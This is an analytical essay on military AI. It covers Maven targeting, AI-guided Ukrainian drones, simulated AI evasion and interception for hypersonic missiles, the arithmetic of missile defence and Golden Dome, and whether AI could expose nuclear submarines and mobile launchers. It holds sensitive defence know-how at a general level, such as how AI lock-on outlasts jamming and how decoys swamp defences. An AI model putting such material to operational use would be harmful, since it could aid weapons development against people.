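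Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that the American government has no single standard for verifying the output of such systems. Officials told CNN that they wanted AI partly to avoid falling behind China. If that is why they started using the tools before agreeing on how to check them, competition with China led them to accept more risk, including the risk of a clash with China.

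### Can rivals copy it?

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, describes a "have, have-not world" in which an enemy becomes obsolete if it cannot match the speed of a system like Maven. Karp has a commercial interest in this argument. RUSI reports that AI is already integral to modernising targeting in China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain. Image recognition is an old and widely available technology, and open-weight language models are only months behind the best closed ones.

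The language model may be the easiest part of Maven to replace. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, it planned to use other companies' models instead. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that connecting a new model to classified systems took a lot of work, but he did not suggest that only Claude could do the job.

A rival would find the rest harder to copy. Maven has been in development for nine years. CENTCOM had to connect all those data sources, and Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that Maven now has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025. A rival would also need satellites and drones to supply the data, and aircraft and missiles to carry out the strikes.

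The American lead in targeting is therefore mostly a lead in adoption, and it may last for years. That supports the lead premise but is a poor reason to hurry the development of frontier models, because a government that is behind would gain more from connecting its sensors and training its staff than from a slightly better model.

### Does speed decide wars?

The opening attack on Iran did have military effects. Heinrichs writes in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* that Iran's rate of missile and drone launches fell by about 90 percent in the first 100 hours. The faster an attacker finds and destroys launchers, the fewer missiles it has to face. But CSIS points out that Iran may also have been saving its remaining weapons, and Israel carried out much of the bombing.

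The attack did not produce a victory. According to Just Security, the United States struck faster than Iranian leaders could react but had nothing ready to exploit the confusion, so the advantage soon faded. Killing Iran's supreme leader on the first day also removed the strongest threat the United States could have used in bargaining, and his son replaced him. By late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks American leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for military success.

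Speed might matter more in a war between the United States and China. Ships, aircraft and mobile launchers move, so a force that acts on a sighting within ten minutes may hit a target it would miss after six hours. The stakes are far higher if the launchers carry nuclear weapons. But China could jam or destroy many of the sensors that supply Maven with data and shoot down many of the aircraft sent to strike, which Iran mostly could not do. The war in Iran is therefore weak evidence of how much AI targeting would help against a major power.

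Chinese planners can see that American forces hit about 1,000 targets in a day, but not how much AI contributed. Most of what they can read about that comes from officials who want funding for Maven and from a company that sells it.

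## AI in missile guidance and missile defence

In Ukraine, AI already steers many cheap explosive drones over the last part of their flight, after jamming has cut them off from their pilots. There is much less evidence that fast missiles use AI, and most published work on this consists of computer simulations. In missile defence, AI could help tell warheads from decoys and allocate interceptors, but it cannot make up for a shortage of them.

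### Guidance in three phases

During the launch phase, a rocket or other engine brings the missile up to speed. Onboard instruments measure every turn and acceleration, and a computer uses these measurements to work out the missile's position. Small errors build up, so in the mid-course phase the missile usually corrects them with satellite navigation such as GPS. In the terminal phase, it either flies to stored coordinates or homes in on the target with a seeker, which may be a camera, a radar or a heat sensor.

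Machine learning is of little use at launch, when there are few decisions to make. In mid-course, it mainly helps with navigation when an enemy jams the satellite signals. Ukraine's long-range drones compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). American Tomahawk cruise missiles have matched terrain against stored maps since the 1980s, but better image recognition now lets a much cheaper aircraft do something similar with an ordinary camera.

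AI has made the biggest difference in the terminal phase. A pilot locks on to a vehicle on a video screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at that image. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains why this defeats many jammers. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, but the software can lock on from about a kilometre away, so the drone no longer needs its radio link by the time it comes within a jammer's range.

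AI might also plan routes and coordinate salvos. Planners have long used software to route missiles around known radars, and a learning system might change the route in flight when a new radar appears. Weapons that exchange data could spread out across several targets, or arrive at one together to overwhelm its defences. The US Air Force has tried this with bombs in its Golden Horde programme, but in the 2021 flight tests the bombs chose from preset "plays". In Ukraine, CSIS found only small experiments with drones that coordinate with each other.

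### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known figures come from CSIS interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, published in March 2025. Drones flown by hand hit their targets about 10 to 20 percent of the time. When software took over the final approach, they hit 70 to 80 percent of the time, so a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures probably overstate the technology's benefit. Drone makers benefit from high numbers, and skilled pilots already managed 30 to 50 percent by hand, so the software helped them less. The software could usually hit a tank, but not necessarily its weakest point. One pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. But in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), another pilot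 said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI targeting.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reported in September 2026 on the country's first large test of AI-guided drones under common rules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, so the result suggests that the technology works against moving vehicles but does not give a precise hit rate. The ministry also said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January, but this could simply be because Ukraine was using many more AI-guided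 drones.

The technology has also spread to longer-range drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 in short-range drones and 2026 in fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets they find there. That comes close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, though Ukraine says that a human still makes every decision to strike.

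A lead in frontier models matters little here. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images, often starting from free software, because the models have to run on cheap chips. Russia has similar weapons. In May 2025 its developers announced serial production of a drone that homes in on its target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to make it harder to copy, which may slow Russian engineers but does not stop them from writing their own.

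### Missiles and published simulations

Speed makes the same task much harder for a missile. A drone flying at 30 metres a second that locks on from a kilometre away has about half a minute to correct its course. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers that distance in less than a second, and the heat of its flight can interfere with its sensors.

*Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes what AI already does for drones, but for missiles it mostly describes what AI could do, such as helping one hold its course through jamming. Armed forces keep the details of their missiles' seekers secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that missiles don't use AI. The American LRASM anti-ship missile, in service since 2018, can find a ship with its own sensors when satellite navigation fails, but its makers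 have not revealed how much of this depends on machine learning.

Chinese researchers have published a good deal about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high altitude, then glides towards its target and can turn on the way, which makes its path hard to predict. In 2021 Chinese military scientists proposed an AI flight-control system that they thought could make hypersonic weapons more than ten times as accurate, according to Chen's *China military researchers pinpoint AI for hypersonic weapons accuracy*. The Star's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI* (2022) describes a defensive system from a Chinese air force academy that would predict a glide vehicle's path and give defenders three minutes to respond.

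Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program controls a simulated vehicle over many flights, receives a score for each and adjusts itself to score higher. Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, examines a 2022 paper from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that used this method to train a neural network to steer a glider away from interceptors. The trained network can calculate the next manoeuvre very quickly, which matters on a vehicle with little computing power.

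Similar methods can train interceptors. *A Coverage-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Method* (2026), from Harbin Institute of Technology, describes a way to steer several vehicles together against a target that turns sharply. In simulation, it was more accurate than existing methods and needed much less computing than those that search for the best path. *Curriculum learning-based missile guidance law for intercepting maneuvering targets with high-speed*, from Beihang University in Beijing, describes a program trained on easy interceptions before hard ones. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) cites similar studies going back to 2019, several by American researchers.

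In a simulation, the researchers decide how the opponent behaves and how much each side can see. A real glider would have to detect an interceptor before it could dodge it, and would lose speed and range with every sharp turn. Osborn found no proof that China has put the Nanjing method into a weapon. Gliders still mostly follow manoeuvres that engineers program before launch. In 2025, a Chinese state newspaper credited the DF-17 missile with a "stronger defense penetrating capability". The newspaper did not mention AI and had reason to exaggerate.

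### The arithmetic of missile defence

To stop a long-range ballistic missile, defenders have to complete five steps. Satellites detect the heat from its engine, and radars and other satellites then track it. After the engine burns out, the missile releases its warheads, often with decoys, and the defenders have to tell the warheads from the decoys. They then assign interceptors to the warheads. Finally, they use sensors to check which warheads the interceptors have hit.

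Suppose 100 warheads are on their way and the defenders fire two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has a 0.6 chance of hitting, both miss with a probability of

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

so 16 warheads get through. If better guidance raises the chance to 0.8, the probability that both miss falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and 4 get through. That is a large improvement, but four nuclear warheads could still destroy much of four cities. The calculation also assumes that the two misses are independent. If one software error makes both interceptors miss, the second adds nothing.

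If the attacker also releases nine decoys with each warhead and the defenders cannot tell them from the warheads, the defenders face 1,000 objects instead of 100. They then need 2,000 interceptors instead of 200 to stop as many warheads. If they have only 200 and fire each at a different object, they will stop about 12 of the 100 warheads.

AI could therefore help most with discrimination, the task of telling warheads from decoys. In space a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, but it may spin, cool or reflect radar differently, and a learning program can combine many of these faint differences. Suppose it dismisses 90 percent of the decoys but also 5 percent of the warheads. The defenders would then fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 90 decoys and 95 warheads, using 370 interceptors instead of 2,000. If each shot had a 0.6 chance of hitting, about 20 warheads would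 get through, including the five the program dismissed.

The program is limited by its data. It needs examples of a rival's decoys, which the rival hides. An attacker can also put each warhead inside a balloon that looks like the empty decoy balloons, and software can't tell them apart unless a sensor can measure a difference. Collins (2026), the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that a new radar in Alaska was helping to identify warheads, but that the first two prototypes of a satellite for the same purpose would not launch until 2029. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's satellites for tracking missiles are also late, partly because the Pentagon overestimated how ready the technology was.

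Better assignment offers a smaller gain. If each of the 200 interceptors picked one of 100 warheads at random, about 13 warheads would face no interceptor, and about 30 would get through instead of 16. Finding the best assignment is difficult because there are 100^200, or 10^400, ways to match 200 interceptors to 100 warheads. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes using a language model for the task, notes that no known method solves this class of problem quickly in every case. But a good approximate answer is usually enough, and ordinary software can often find one. Collins said his agency was using AI to allocate weapons, which he considered especially important against large raids in several waves.

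Defenders need fewer interceptors if they can quickly tell which warheads they have hit. If they fire one interceptor at each of 100 warheads and then fire again only at the 40 that survive, they use 140 interceptors. Firing two at every warhead from the start would use 200, and 16 warheads would get through in either case. The first method works only if the second interceptor has time to reach its target, so AI that judges hits faster would make it possible more often.

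None of this helps much against an attacker who sends more warheads. With 200 warheads against 200 interceptors, the defenders get one shot at each, and 40 get through even if each shot has a 0.8 chance of hitting. With 300 warheads, at least 100 would get through even if every interceptor hit. The main American defence against intercontinental missiles has 44 interceptors, enough to fire two at each of 22 warheads, and it has hit its target in a little over half of its tests. The United States built it to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea.

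Recent wars have shown how quickly interceptors run out. By April 2026, American forces had fired hundreds of THAAD interceptors, which stop shorter-range missiles, to defend Israel. Ukraine has had more success with cheap interceptors. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a drone that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a slow Russian attack drone, but an operator still selects the target. The interceptor has passed combat tests near Kharkiv.

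Faster drones remain a problem. Ukraine shot down about 40 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones in July and 60 percent in August, and has since reached 85 percent on some days, according to UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. An air force spokesman credited experience and did not mention AI. Russia raised its launches from 2,800 in August to more than 3,500 in September. The spokesman said Ukraine had too few missiles and too little ammunition to do much better.

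### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to build a shield over the whole United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. In August 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now called Golden Dome, explained how it plans to use AI. Software will combine data from military, commercial and allied sensors, choose the best weapon for each threat and assess the damage, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). Operators will choose how much of this to automate, from none of it to all of it, because a large attack may move faster than people can.

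Full automation carries risks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which operated largely automatically, shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen.

Guetlein also disclosed two tests. He said little about the first, in autumn 2025, except that it hit its target and supported the programme's approach to command and control. The second took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Hegseth announced that an autonomous system had found, targeted and destroyed "a multitude of incoming threats", which Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) identifies as drones and cruise missiles. Guetlein's deputy said the tests were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

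The June test is therefore some evidence that AI can coordinate a defence against several slow targets at once, but it doesn't show that the system could pick out nuclear warheads among decoys in space. The Pentagon has published no results that outsiders could check.

The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses costs for Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for 60 percent of that. Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome could require 7,800 space interceptors* explains that they would hit missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning, before they could release decoys. But the engines burn for only three to five minutes, and satellites in low orbit cannot stay above one place.

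According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to have 20 within reach of a launch site at any moment, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each satellite would last about five years, so it would have to build roughly 30,000 over two decades.

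AI could somewhat reduce the number of satellites needed for missile defence by saving time. Suppose a missile's engine burns for 180 seconds, and the defenders take 60 seconds to detect the launch and decide to fire. The interceptor then has 120 seconds to reach the missile. If software cuts the delay to 30 seconds, the interceptor has 150 seconds and can travel about 25 percent farther. It then covers an area about 56 percent larger, so the defenders need roughly a third fewer satellites. But the attacker can cancel this gain by building missiles whose engines burn out sooner. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, identify burn time as a key factor in the size of such a system, and conclude that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

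The CBO judged that the $1.2 trillion system could engage every missile in an attack by North Korea, or in a small attack by Russia or China, but that a full-scale attack by Russia or China could overwhelm it. According to Breaking Defense, the CBO added that "fully engage" does not mean "fully defeat", because no defence works perfectly every time.

Guetlein replied that the CBO had costed the wrong system, using outdated prices for existing technology. "They didn't come and ask us what we're building", he said. His office puts the cost at $185 billion, and a spokesperson said he hoped to save money with AI but gave no details, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026). David Mosher, who heads the CBO's national security division, said in August that his staff had asked for briefings and received none. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed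 repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026), he said they had costed Trump's order, not the Pentagon's plan.

The two estimates are therefore less contradictory than they look. The Pentagon's covers about ten years instead of 20, and perhaps a much smaller system, which would presumably stop fewer missiles. Without any interceptors in orbit, the CBO's total would fall to about $450 billion, and Guetlein has not committed to building those interceptors. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that he told Congress in April that the technology existed but that nobody yet knew whether the Pentagon could build it "at scale" and affordably. He also warned in August that the programme would stop unless Congress found new money.

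### Why a weak defence may still lead to more missiles

Russia and China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have, but the CBO thought they might build more anyway. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and wants to be sure that 50 would reach their targets. Its rival's defence would stop 20 percent of them, so 80 would get through. But the state's planners don't know this, and fear that the defence might stop 80 percent, in which case they would need 250 warheads. If they build that many and the defence stops only 20 percent, 200 would get through. That is more than the 100 the rival would have faced if it had built no defence and the state had not added warheads in response.

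Planners have good reasons to assume the worst about an opponent's missile defences. A missile may take ten years to develop and stay in service for 30, so it has to get past defences that don't exist yet. Planners worry most about retaliation, when they might have only the few missiles that survived a first strike. AI makes defences harder to assess, because a satellite can photograph interceptor silos but not a software update that raises an interceptor's chance of a hit from 0.6 to 0.8 or helps it recognise decoys.

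Britain faced a weak defence of this kind in the 1970s. A treaty limited the Soviet system around Moscow to 100 interceptors, but Britain still spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that added decoys to its submarine missiles so they could get through. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glider, as Russia's answer to American missile defence. The Nanjing research on dodging interceptors appeared more than two years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, which suggests Chinese engineers were also preparing for defences the United States had not yet built.

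Some people dispute that missile defence drives rivals to build more weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research organisation, contrasts the theory that leaving the United States vulnerable reassures nuclear rivals with the growth of Chinese, Russian and North Korean arsenals. Those arsenals grew while American defences remained small, so defence cannot be the only cause. But the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002, and since then its rivals have had to allow for the chance that a small system would grow into a large one.

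A rival doesn't have to match spending on missile defence dollar for dollar. At two interceptors per warhead, each new warhead or convincing decoy forces the defenders to buy two more interceptors. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, defended Golden Dome in 2025 by pointing to China's heavy investment in hypersonic and space weapons. Chinese officials can use Golden Dome to justify those same weapons, an example of a security dilemma.

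## AI and the survival of nuclear forces

A missile defence too weak to stop Russia's or China's entire arsenal might still stop the few missiles left after a surprise attack. The number left would depend largely on how well the victim had hidden them, and AI may help an attacker find them. Public evidence suggests that no state can yet find all of a major power's submarines and mobile missiles, and that none is likely to be able to for many years. But a government cannot be sure what its rival can find, and some precautions it might take would make nuclear war more likely.

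### Why the stakes are highest here

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do intolerable damage in return. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can use them. States protect their weapons by hardening them (for example, in reinforced silos), hiding them, and building enough that some should survive, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of work by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks called mobile launchers. Britain relies on submarines alone.

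As long as a state can retaliate, even a much stronger rival has to treat it carefully. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. Its economy is minuscule compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. By the same reasoning, a nuclear power could fall behind in AI without risking conquest, unless AI helps its rival destroy or disable its weapons.

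If AI did help a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces, the arms race argument's premise about stakes would be stronger here than in any other field. Falling behind in codebreaking exposes a state's secrets, but losing the ability to retaliate might force it to give way over its territory or form of government. Its leaders would therefore have reason to act before the rival was ready.

### The case for growing vulnerability

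Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. They put the chance in 2017 at about 90 percent. If an attacker fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 accuracy and about two at the 2017 accuracy.

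AI had little to do with this change, because silos don't move and satellites photographed them long ago. AI matters more for mobile weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, which probably collect more data than its analysts can study. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, described how AI could help. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an American agency could train software on the pictures and use it to search satellite images for similar vehicles.

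Striking a mobile launcher quickly matters as much as recognising it. Suppose a launcher drives off at 50 kilometres an hour just after a satellite photographs it. After an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. After 15 minutes, the circle covers only about 490 square kilometres, so an attacker whose warheads arrive by then needs far fewer of them to bombard all of it.

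Submarines are harder to find because radar does not penetrate seawater. Software might help find them by combining several weak clues that may not be convincing individually. Passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, might pick up a faint hum. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a pattern on the sea surface that a radar satellite might detect. Intercepted radio messages could narrow the search.

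The most ambitious recent version of the argument is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, since much of a satellite's price goes to engineers and paperwork. The leading state could then watch the oceans with many radar and laser satellites and send underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites found. A rival without such AI could not afford to build new weapons as fast as the leader learned to destroy them.

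### The arithmetic of finding every submarine

A disarming attack has to destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time. Suppose a state has five submarines at sea, and its rival has a 0.5 chance of finding and sinking each one. If the five chances are independent, the rival gets all five with a probability of

0.5^5 = 0.03

so at least one survives with a probability of 0.97. If the rival's chance against each submarine rises to 0.9, it gets all five with a probability of 0.59, and at least one survives with a probability of 0.41. That is a huge improvement for the attacker, but it still leaves a 41 percent risk of nuclear retaliation.

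The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. Submarines of the same class make similar noises, so a method that finds one may find them all. A broken code could also reveal a whole fleet, as happened to German U-boats in the Second World War. In the extreme case, the rival finds either every submarine or none.

| Chance of finding each submarine | At least one of five survives, if independent | At least one survives, if fully correlated |
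|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Most real cases would fall between the two columns. Suppose a new detection method has an even chance of working against this class of submarine. If it works, the rival has a 0.95 probability of finding each submarine, and if it doesn't, 0.05. The average probability of finding each one is still 0.5, but the probability of finding all five is now 0.39 instead of 0.03. The chance that all five escape rises by the same amount, so correlation makes the outcome of an attack more variable. It also means one remedy, such as a new code or a quieter propeller, could protect the whole fleet.

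A state can reduce the correlation by keeping different kinds of weapons, because sonar that detects submarines won't detect trucks. This would help less if Pimpale is right that the same radar satellites could find both.

Attackers cannot rehearse a strike meant to destroy another country's nuclear forces. Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people would have to go right. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, it would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Real plans include backups, but nobody could test whether the backups were good enough. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

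Some strategists think an attack could be worthwhile even if it didn't destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics believe that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, while supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If American leaders think this way, Chinese leaders have reason to worry about improvements in American detection long before their forces become completely vulnerable.

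### The limits of ocean sensing

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why more data and better software may not reveal every submarine. Searching a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine. Software that made a million such decisions an hour, and was wrong once in 100,000, would raise ten false alarms an hour in waters that might hold only a few submarines. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines.

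False alarms also disrupt tracking, because the software joins successive detections into a track, and a series of false alarms can look like a moving submarine. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become too dense, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A more intelligent AI would use the data better, but it could not recover information that the sensors never collected.

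A submarine's movement also makes it harder to find. Suppose a ship's sonar detects everything within a certain distance, and the ship can sweep an area completely in ten days. It would be sure to find a stationary submarine in that time. But a moving submarine may enter water the ship has already searched, so the ship could never be certain of finding it. A 95 percent chance would take about 30 days, and a 99 percent chance more than 40.

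A hunter can avoid this search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. American submarines did this so well during parts of the Cold War that one admiral recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Soviet submarines were noisy and the United States had many attack submarines, but both advantages have since shrunk. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Underwater drones could add more hunters, but they lack endurance and may reveal themselves when they send messages.

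Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, which strategists call bastions. New sensors are easier to install and maintain there than off an enemy's coast, so the side hiding its submarines can often use the sensors first. Stefanick describes an American submarine searching for a Chinese one while China uses sensors to search for the American submarine. If China is three times as likely as the American submarine to succeed in any given hour, it will make the first detection about three times out of four.

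Sanchez (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, a survey of the technology. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the gain would be gradual. He thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In the abstract for an MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a ballistic missile submarine), he explained that quantum sensors don't address the main difficulties, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large technical advances.

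This contradicts Pimpale's argument, and Sanchez's is stronger for now. Making satellites ten times cheaper doesn't help if a slow, deep submarine leaves too faint a trace for them to detect. Stefanick also found no evidence that radar can reliably track such submarines across the open ocean. However, Sanchez had to rely on unclassified research, and nobody can rule out that AI will help invent a new kind of sensor.

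A team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at a Chinese helicopter research institute, described an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent, according to Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines*. The figure comes from simulations. Asia Times reports that two RUSI researchers, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, found no proof that China had built and tested the sensor network the system would need.

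American missile submarines are less vulnerable than most. They can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's ability to hunt submarines remains much more limited beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast. He also warned that America's undersea advantages are eroding. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), a debate over Lieber and Press's work, Snyder and Pelopidas objected that the work gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable.

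Lieber and Press's argument applies better to weaker states, which they expect to struggle most to protect their nuclear forces. It is less clear whether it applies to China. Chinese submarines have been noisier than American ones, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be sure of finding China's submarines in a crisis.

### Mobile launchers and deception

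Launchers on land are easier to see, but their crews can do a lot to avoid being tracked. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies vastly underestimated how hard tracking is because they assumed crews would operate the launchers badly. Crews can hide in tunnels, move in short bursts between satellite passes and hang nets over stretches of road. They can also put out decoys, which make tracking harder just as they make missile defence harder. If a launcher leaves a tunnel alongside several decoys, the attacker has to start the search for it again.

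*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's MIT thesis, estimated that tracking launchers with radar would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. If AI made satellites ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the price would fall to tens of billions, which the United States could afford. But the countermeasures would still work, and many cost little. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, concluded more cautiously that simple countermeasures could defeat persistent tracking, but that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

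AI can also help states hide their nuclear forces. Edward Geist of RAND argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that states could use it to plan better deception, and that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy agrees that the problem is extremely hard but doubts that it is impossible for very advanced AI. An approximate answer is often good enough for assigning interceptors, but it would be no use to an attacker if it missed three launchers.

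The attacker's need for near-certainty therefore favours the defender, who can often manage without the best AI. A state worried about its launchers may gain more from tunnels, decoys and well-trained crews than from a better language model. Losing the ability to retaliate would be disastrous, but a state that is second in AI need not lose it, which limits what the stakes premise can prove.

### Interference with nuclear command

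An attacker might instead try to stop the victim's leaders from using the weapons that survive. Leaders need warning of an attack, a way to consult each other and a way to send orders. The American network that provides these has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and command aircraft.

Hackers might blind some sensors or delay an order, and AI has greatly improved the skills they would need. But the effects would probably be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner recovered. Governments keep the most important systems off the internet and maintain several ways of sending the same order. Some also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass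 on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership.

The attackers would also have to enter the network well in advance and stay hidden, and they could not test their plan on the real system. Since victims often cannot tell spying from preparation for war, even a spy who only wanted to read messages could cause a nuclear crisis if discovered.

False warnings are probably a greater danger than a complete shutdown. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that hackers could take over a warning system, but they might confuse it or make its operators doubt what it shows. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An operator who knew that hackers could create or hide such signals would find it harder to decide what to believe.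 Britain, China, France and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons (Horowitz, 2026), but AI could still affect the information people use to make them.

### When a state believes it is vulnerable

A state responds to what it thinks its rival can do. In 2018 Geist and Andrew Lohn, also then at RAND, considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take catastrophic risks, according to ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage similarly argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that fears one may feel it has to strike first.

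Such a belief would be hard to disprove, because a rival cannot see software that suddenly gets more out of existing satellite images, just as it cannot see an update to an interceptor. Winter-Levy warns of "windows of vulnerability" when AI improves faster than other states can protect their forces. A navy needs many years to design and build a new submarine, while frontier models improve every few months. The United States had such an advantage over Soviet submarines for a time during the Cold War and did not attack, which is somewhat reassuring, but its advantage was never large enough to disarm the Soviet Union completely.

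One response is to build more weapons. In 2023 Lieber and Press, in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years. The Pentagon projected at the time that China would have at least 1,500 by 2035. China's leaders have not explained the increase, and American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons would be reason enough without AI. Russia's concern about missile defence seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead very long distances. Fearon treats this as a sign of how states would respond if AI threatened their missiles.

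A government can change its launch orders in a day, while new weapons take years to build. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It might also let lower-ranking officers launch if they lose contact with the capital, or order mobile launchers to drive faster and submarines to communicate less. Each of these steps makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed and an accident more likely.

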